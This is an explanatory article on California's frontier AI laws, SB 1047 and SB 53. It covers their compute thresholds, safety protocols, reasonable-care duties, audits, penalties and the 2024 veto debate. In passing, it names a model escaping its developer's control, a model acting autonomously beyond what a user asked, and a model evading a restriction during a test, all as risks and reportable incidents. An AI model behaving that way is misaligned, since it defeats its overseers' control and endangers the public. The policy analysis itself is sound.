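# From SB 1047 to SB 53: how California moved from safety duties to disclosure duties for frontier AI developers

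## Safety duties, disclosure duties and the companies' own frameworks

Many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in California, and the state's legislature has twice passed bills, both written by state senator Scott Wiener, to guard against disasters that those systems might cause. The first, SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the second, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but leaves most of the plan's content to them.

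A duty to take reasonable care is a substantive duty because the law requires certain conduct, or a certain standard of conduct, whatever the company has said about itself. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information, but does not itself set how safe the company's conduct must be. California moved most of the way from substantive duties to disclosure duties in twelve months, and by the end of 2026 its governor was proposing a partial return to substantive duties.

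### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. The chatbots and coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run on such models. Lawmakers wanted a threshold that a company could check before it started training, so both bills set one at more than 10^26 computing operations. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, the size at which SB 1047 would have begun to regulate clusters, would take about twelve days at full speed to reach that threshold.

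Computing power is only a rough measure of a model's danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, point out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's computing-power threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the California Legislature declared that AI without proper human control might help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack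 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Evidence that frontier models could be dangerous grew stronger after 2024. In August of that year METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that language models gave detailed advice on biological weapons but did not help substantially more than a search engine. By the time of METR's updated review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI had judged that one of its systems, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

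The legislature first took up the subject when the evidence was thin. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave no time to act if AI abilities jump suddenly. People disagree about the two bills in large part because they differ on which of these mistakes they fear more.

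### The frameworks that companies wrote before the law

Developers began publishing safety policies before a statute required them to. In 2023 METR proposed that AI companies write down in advance which model abilities would be too dangerous to release without protection, and what they would do if they found them. By August 2024 three companies had published detailed policies of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used ascending safety levels modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework scored each model from "low" to "critical" in several categories of risk, and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set Critical Capability Levels.

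In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had also promised to publish such frameworks. They said they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and no regulator could enforce it.

To see how the usual parts fit together, suppose a developer fears that its next model might help an amateur make a known pathogen.

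- The *capability threshold* in its framework is this: the model counts as dangerous if biology graduates do at least twice as well on a written planning exercise with the model as with a search engine.
- For the *test*, forty graduates sit the exercise, twenty with each tool. The developer first switches off the model's refusals, since otherwise the test would understate what the model can do. Nine of the twenty who use the model pass, against four of the twenty who use the search engine. Nine is more than twice four, so the model has crossed the threshold.
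- That triggers the *safeguards*: filters against dangerous answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
- Under the *decision rule*, the company may release the model only if outside testers spend two weeks trying to get past the filters and fail.

If the threshold were "three times" instead of "twice", the same test result would fall below it. The company could then sell the model without the filters or the two-week trial and still comply fully with its framework. Much of the safety depends on that one number, and under a voluntary framework the company alone chooses it.

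METR's 2025 review compared twelve company frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven included a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. The framework of the Canadian company Cohere covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR did not list biological weapons among the threats it addressed. All twelve included provisions for the company to revise them later. Some of this variety is reasonable because the companies build different products, but it means that an outsider learns rather little from the mere fact that a company has a framework.

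### Three kinds of rule

A state that gives plans like these legal force must choose what to hold the company to. Food safety regulators have faced the same choice for longer, for example with plants that cook chicken.

The state can set a results rule, which limits the level of *Salmonella* allowed in samples of the finished meat. The plant decides how to meet the limit, and an inspector only needs to swab the meat and have the sample tested in a laboratory.

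A reviewed-plan rule instead requires a firm to write a plan, which the state can then judge. The US Department of Agriculture has regulated meat and poultry this way since 1996, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) describes how the firm charts its process, lists the hazards at each stage and identifies the points at which it can control them. The firm sets its own limit for each point and writes down how it will check the limit and what it will do after a failure. No official has to approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors may read the plan and the records, and the government can later find the firm in violation because the plan itself does not meet the government's requirements.

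A published-plan rule is looser. The plant must post its plan on the door and follow it. If the plant promises to cook chicken to 74°C and an inspector measures 65°C, it has broken the law. If it had promised only 65°C, it would have complied, and an inspector who thought that temperature too low could only complain, as any customer can.

Coglianese and Lazer call rules that make firms plan "management-based regulation", and contrast them with rules about results and rules that prescribe a technology. They do not treat the published-plan rule as a separate type. They count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to change how a firm behaves.

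According to Coglianese and Lazer, the reason to let a firm write its own plan is that it usually knows most about its risks and the cheapest ways to control them. The approach suits industries in which firms differ and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI seems to fit both conditions. A *Salmonella* count reveals danger before anybody falls ill, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might one day help with a weapon. A rule based only on results would therefore be very hard to write, which partly explains why both California bills relied on company plans.

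In the same analysis, Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm may avoid planning if the regulator could force it to act on what it finds. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that saves it $1 million. Planning is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, and it will plan if the work costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to carry out for $2 million, the average drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not plan. The law can make planning compulsory, but the firm then has an incentive to hide the expensive measure. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that if a regulator cannot evaluate the planning, firms will probably carry out plans that keep their own costs down. By this reasoning, a company whose only duty is to comply with its own plan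 has a reason to promise less.

How much this matters depends on how far the firm's interest and the public's coincide. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms only to plan, yet about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. These projects often saved the firm money. An AI company has strong reasons of its own to avoid a catastrophe, but its interest probably coincides only partly with the public's, because it would bear only part of the harm from one while bearing the whole cost of a delayed release.

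The power to judge a plan is also of little use without people able to use it. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that the Department of Agriculture's inspectors typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the plans. But the department also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in the meat, so a bad sample could still reveal a weak plan.

### Where the two bills differ

Both California bills combine safety and disclosure duties, so the usual summary, that SB 1047 regulated safety and SB 53 regulates transparency, is slightly oversimplified. SB 1047 also let developers write their own safety and security protocols and required them to publish redacted copies. SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

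The two bills differ in whether anyone outside the company can judge its safety plan inadequate. Under SB 1047, a developer's protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and the Attorney General, and ultimately a court, could have held it to that standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The statute lists topics that a framework must address, so a developer that left out thresholds altogether would probably be in breach, but one that set a laxer threshold than a careful developer would choose would not be. The state can act against a company that breaks its commitments or misleads the public about them, but it has no standard for judging whether those commitments are too weak.

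### Legitimacy

Much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow, according to *What is California's AI safety law?* from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats this convergence as a promising base for a federal statute. It can also look as if the industry wrote its own rules and the state approved them.

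Which of these descriptions is fairer is a question about legitimacy. A rule or rule-maker is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept it, beyond fear of a penalty. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road may be afraid of the camera, but may also accept the light because an elected council, in the driver's view, had the right to put it there, did so for everybody's safety, and could be persuaded by residents to move it if it proved to be a mistake.

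Legitimacy is separate from safety. Even if a company chose the same threshold that an independent panel would have chosen, Californians could still ask why the choice was the company's. An elected legislature has the authority to choose but can choose badly. SB 53 has some claim to legitimacy because the state Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and anyone can now read the frameworks and criticise them. But the companies that set the thresholds also profit when their models fall below them, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insisted in the parallel European debate that companies should not "grade their own homework". It remains an open question whether the public has good reason to accept safety rules that the regulated companies write for themselves and, if it does not yet, what additional safeguards would give it one.

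### Main events, February 2024 to December 2026

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- May 2024: Sixteen AI companies sign the voluntary commitments in Seoul.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: The Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it. He then convenes the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on what should replace it.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
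- 18 March 2025: The Governor of California's office releases the Working Group's draft report.
- 17 June 2025: The Working Group publishes its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).
- July to September 2025: Legislators add a requirement for independent audits to SB 53 and then remove it.
- 12 September 2025: The Assembly passes SB 53, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).
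- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- July 2026: An incident at OpenAI raises the question of what the law obliges a developer to report.
- September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, on a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 September he issues the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which calls for recommendations on stronger safety laws. The order revives parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported.
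- 18 November 2026: The resulting state report proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, in the words of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- 1 December 2026: Newsom announces a further order to prepare state agencies for new AI safety laws, with four lawmakers' bills already in draft. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reports that the new legislature takes its oath on 7 December, and that any special session to pass the bills will more likely fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra.

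## What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions after that. Newsom vetoed the enrolled bill of 3 September, which both houses had passed. Amendments had already removed some of the strictest duties.

### The models and harms that the bill covered

The bill would have regulated "covered models". Until the end of 2026, a model would have been covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer could have estimated the cost itself, as long as the estimate was reasonable.

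The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have reset the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from June of that year, acknowledged that legislators might one day have to change it. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

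SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer in its own right if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Below that level, the company would have had no duties, and the original developer would have remained responsible.

The bill set its line at nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered", and the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after far less fine-tuning, on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures that the committee treated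 with caution.

The enrolled text would have made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error. It probably would not have helped developers much, because the bill also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled".

The harms that the bill set out to prevent, which it called critical harms, had to be very large:

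- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
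- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not say how many casualties count as "mass", and the last item left a court to decide what counts as comparable. A harm fell outside the definition if the model had only passed on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The word "ordinary" was a late addition. Calvin explained it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon, the result would still count as a critical harm, even though a specialist could have found the papers.

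### Before training

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put in place security suited to the risks, to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The bill expressly included attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning highly skilled adversaries with large resources.

The bill would also have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run, the model and all derivatives under their control. They would have had to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model. Earlier wording had alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. The enrolled bill did not require developers to control copies that other people ran.

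The main document was the safety and security protocol. In it the developer had to describe, among other things:

- how it would test the model for an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- how the tests allowed for changes that people might make to the model after training;
- the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown;
- how it could modify the protocol itself.

The developer had to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. A promise to "test thoroughly" would presumably have been too vague, while a promise to give two outside teams ten days each with the model would have been specific enough. Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and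 the Attorney General could demand the full text. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

Much of this resembled the frameworks that companies had already published, so Senator Wiener's office could present the bill as a "light touch" measure that wrote the largest companies' voluntary commitments into law. But unlike the voluntary frameworks, the bill would have held developers to a standard of care they did not set themselves. They could choose their own tests and thresholds, but the protections in their protocols had to satisfy the duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

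Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would also have had duties. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and method of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. The Attorney General could have requested the operator's records, giving the state a second way to find out about a large training run if the developer didn't disclose it.

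### Before use or release

After building the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

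These duties would have applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company would have had to meet them even before using an unreleased model to work on its own software, because a model with access to a company's systems could do damage long before it reaches customers.

The bill's strongest provision would have barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The word "unreasonable" allowed some risk, but the bill set no numerical limit. The developer would have made the initial judgement, without needing an official's approval. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing system. The courts would have dealt with any misjudgement afterwards.

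### After release

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with all the developer duties described so far, including reasonable care. The auditor would therefore have had to form some view of whether the developer's protocol was good enough, as well as check whether the developer had followed it. The bill gave the auditor a right to see unredacted material and required the developer to publish the audit report with the same limited redactions as the protocol. The state had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so auditors might have worked through the whole first year without them.

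The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and again every year. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol might be insufficient even if the company complied with it. Because the Attorney General could sue over the weaknesses it disclosed, the officer would have had a strong incentive to write as little as possible. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar point about firms that hide expensive findings. The auditor's access to internal documents would have partly remedied this.

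The last continuing duty was to report safety incidents. An incident counted if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- the model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested;
- somebody stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
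- somebody made unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. For example, a developer would have had to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights even if the thieves never ran the copy. The 72 hours would have started when the developer discovered the incident or when it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, so the developer could not have waited for its own investigation to finish.

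The definition still left room for argument. If a model evaded a restriction during a test and engineers stopped it within minutes, the company could have said that nothing had demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy feared that the definition would miss dangerous behaviour that a user had asked for, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The other categories would have covered some of those cases, but only if the use was unauthorised or a control had failed.

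### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is the usual standard in the law of negligence. Calvin describes it as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The California Legislature listed four considerations for a court that had to decide whether a developer had met it:

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
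- how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The bill listed the quality of the protocol separately from compliance with it, so a developer could not win a case by showing perfect compliance alone.

Suppose the imaginary developer from the earlier example, whose model slightly more than doubled the pass rate of biology graduates, has a protocol that sets the threshold at "three times". The company releases the model without filters, as the protocol allows, and an amateur uses it to cause an outbreak.

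The Attorney General could accept that the company had kept every promise in its protocol, and still show that competitors had acted when the pass rate doubled and that the company's own biologists had advised it to do the same. Suppose also that filters and further testing would have cost $5 million and removed a 2% chance of a $500 million loss. They would have saved $10 million on average, twice their cost, so a careful developer would have paid for them. The court could conclude that the protocol itself was inadequate. If the law had required only that the company follow its own protocol, the case would have ended once the Attorney General accepted that it had.

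Real cases would have been much harder to prove. Nobody could put a figure like 2% on such a risk with any confidence. Only a handful of companies build comparably powerful models, and if they all settled on "three times", the comparison with competitors would count in favor of each of them. That comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still find them all careless, but it would need another measure of what a careful developer does.

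SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks by 2027 and every year afterwards. The guidance could have included more specific versions of the developers' duties. Developers would have had to consider it but could have chosen not to follow it. A court could still have asked why a company had ignored it, so the state would probably have shaped the meaning of reasonable care over time. In the first year, developers would have had to guess what reasonable care required, and their competitors' practices would have been the best clue.

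### Penalties and court orders

Only the Attorney General could enforce the developers' duties in court. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, although the Assembly Judiciary Committee thought existing personal injury law would probably let them claim damages from a negligent developer.

The maximum penalty depended on C, the market cost of the computing power that the developer had used to train the model:

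- first violation: 0.10 × C
- any later violation: 0.30 × C

Training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations at $1 per 10^18 would cost $300 million in computing power (C). The maximum penalty would then have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one. For a model just above the bill's threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million, which is 2% of the smallest amount of damage the bill counted as a critical harm. Penalties of this size would probably not have deterred a large company by themselves, but the Attorney General could also have sought compensation and punitive damages, which the formula did not limit.

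The Attorney General could have sought the penalty only if a violation had caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm would not have needed to be a critical harm, so injury to one person would have been enough. A company would not have been fined for a poor protocol that had caused no such harm and posed no imminent risk or threat.

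The enrolled text would have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, or a declaration of what the law required, over any violation. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, published an account in which the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, but the text contains no such limit. According to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a demanding test that a state can nevertheless meet before anyone is hurt. The state could therefore have sued over a weak protocol in advance, though it would have had to argue its case without an accident as evidence.

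Cluster operators would have faced smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material in a report would have faced penalties on the same scale. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and let courts disregard company structures a developer had set up to avoid liability unreasonably.

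### The Board of Frontier Models and the whistleblower rules

A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's computing thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to state Senate confirmation: one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members.

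No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry's representative would have had to come from outside the frontier developers, or at least have given up any shares in them. Whoever appointed a member could remove that member at any time, so the board would have been less independent of politicians than of companies. The board could not license models or fine anyone.

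The whistleblower rules addressed a problem that current and former employees of AI companies had described in an open letter in early June 2024. Ordinary protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried these employees were not illegal. SB 1047 would have protected people who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and the model was not a covered model. The protection would have extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

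SB 1047 would also have required developers to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, update each person who used it monthly, and pass complaints every quarter to directors and officers not implicated in them. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, with redactions, if that served the public interest. Because the state had few AI specialists of its own, employees might have been its best source of evidence about whether a company's tests were any good.

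### What had gone before the veto

Some of the amendments made in summer 2024 strengthened the bill. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a company could not test a model it had not yet trained. The committee instead required every developer of a covered model to carry out a risk assessment. It also replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition.

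But the same June amendments replaced a duty not to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained with a duty to take other reasonable measures against such risks. From then on, no version of the bill prohibited developers from training a model.

Legislators amended the bill again on 3 July and 19 August, the second time partly at Anthropic's suggestion. The table compares the committee's June text with the enrolled bill.

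| Subject | June 2024 | Enrolled bill, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Specific tests | Developer sets them out before training | Developer records them before use or release |
| Outside check | From 2028, an accredited auditor's certificate before use or release | From 2026, a yearly audit |
| Bar on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable critical harm |
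| Uses under the bar | Commercial or public use | Any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Signed filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance |
| Penalties | Available without harm | Only after harm or where there is imminent risk |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named in the text | Injunctions, with neither named |
| State body | Frontier Model Division under a board of five | Government Operations Agency, with a board of nine |
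| Public access to the protocol | None required | Redacted copy |

The change from "reasonable assurance" in the June text to "reasonable care" in the September text attracted attention, but its effect is hard to judge. Reasonable assurance required a developer to have good grounds to believe that its model was safe enough, while reasonable care concerned the developer's conduct. A developer that took every sensible precaution but still did not know whether its model was safe would have failed the June standard and met the September one, though the separate bar on release would still have applied if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The June text also said that assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so the earlier standard was less strict than it sounds.

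The loss of the auditor's certificate probably mattered more. It was the only requirement in the June text that someone outside the company agree before a model went into use. In July, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments replaced it with the yearly audit, which could find fault only with what a company was already doing. The August amendments then moved the start of the audits from 2028 to 2026 and extended the bar on release to internal use. Calvin's overview of the amendments, which presented them as answers to stakeholders' concerns, listed neither of these stricter changes.

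The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed companies' certifications every year, published summaries, released anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could have charged developers fees to fund this work. Instead, the Government Operations Agency would have written the rules and guidance, and companies would have sent their statements and incident reports directly to the Attorney General. The state could still have found a company's safety plan inadequate, but without the office most likely to notice the problem. The enrolled bill neither required anyone to publish the incident reports nor funded technical staff to read them.

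The legislature also dropped a requirement largely unrelated to catastrophic risk, which would have made developers and computing cluster operators publish uniform prices so that start-ups could buy access on fair terms. The enrolled bill kept the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but the plan depended on money that the legislature had not yet provided.

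## The dispute over SB 1047 and the veto of September 2024

SB 1047 divided both Democrats and AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* listed Elon Musk, the newspaper's editorial board and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry among the supporters. Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi were among the opponents. Several arguments in Newsom's veto message had already appeared in letters opponents sent that summer.

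### Supporters

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their main complaint was that only voluntary promises restrained the companies. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), the group's director wrote that the public was left "hoping for self-regulation and voluntary commitments". The group also said that 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. Few voters can have known the bill in detail, so the figure is better evidence of support for AI regulation in general than for this particular bill.

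*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) made the fullest case for SB 1047, calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". The bill required no licence or official permission, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not make a company liable for a catastrophe that happened despite reasonable care. The professors argued that companies had "massive incentives" to neglect precautions, and pointed to Boeing, which regulators had allowed to regulate itself, with "horrific" results.

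Bengio and colleagues also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Wiener said much the same, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a developer would have had to write a protocol, hire an auditor and file statements whether or not the risks were real. A company that thought the risks imaginary could reasonably have objected to the cost.

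People who had worked inside the companies could describe things that outsiders could not check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its June analysis of the bill with the employees' open letter, whose signatories feared harms ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI that might lead to human extinction. In August two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's opposition to the bill, DailyAI reported in *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

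### Opponents in industry

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier models. It said that the risk of models helping people make biological or nuclear weapons was a matter of national security, and that the federal government had the agencies, expertise and international contacts to handle it. It also said that few people understood both AI and weapons, and that states competing to hire them would spread this expertise too thinly. OpenAI was content for states to legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

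Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That is nearly right, since the company's objection to the safety protocols and the Attorney General's role was that a state would be in charge of them. The weak point in OpenAI's case was that Congress had passed none of the federal bills the company supported. Mission Local noted in 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

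Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, and Google also wrote to him with concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Supporters replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company could avoid it only by leaving the market of the world's fifth-largest economy. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed this because it found nothing in the text that tied the duties to doing business in the state. It concluded that developers could avoid the duties by moving out of California.

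Andreessen Horowitz, which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, also feared for start-ups. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold would have successors above that threshold in about twenty months. But to be covered, a model also had to use more than $100 million worth of computing power in training. Few start-ups could spend that on one training run, though several had raised as much from investors. The firm also said that three existing models, including GPT-4, exceeded the bill's lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and the developers had trained all three from scratch.

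A coalition of trade and advocacy groups made a broader objection in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), writing that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already made it a crime to build a bioweapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and that American software regulation had usually begun when a product reached its users. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) likewise wanted the state to enforce existing law against illegal uses and to match any new rules to national standards.

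Anthropic gave the best answer to this objection, although it did not support the bill at the time. Anthropic (2024) wrote in July that no court would blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Criminal law also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or to escape.

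The argument fits less well with open models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source software, opposed the bill. Although the shutdown duty did not extend to other people's copies, a developer would still have had to judge before release what strangers might do with the model. If the model was dangerous enough, the only lawful choice might have been to keep it closed. Supporters could accept that outcome, since mistakes are hardest to correct in a model that nobody can recall.

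### The letter from eight members of Congress

On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form. Roll Call reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. The members admitted that the step was unusual, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

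They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill focused on extreme misuse and "hypothetical existential risks". Four days later, after the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) restated the case against the bill to the Speaker of the Assembly. They argued that the standards, benchmarks and tests the bill relied on were underdeveloped, so there was a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. As an alternative, they proposed controlling the physical tools that people need to make biological or nuclear weapons. Such controls would help against a pathogen, which somebody has to grow in a laboratory, but not against a cyberattack on a power grid.

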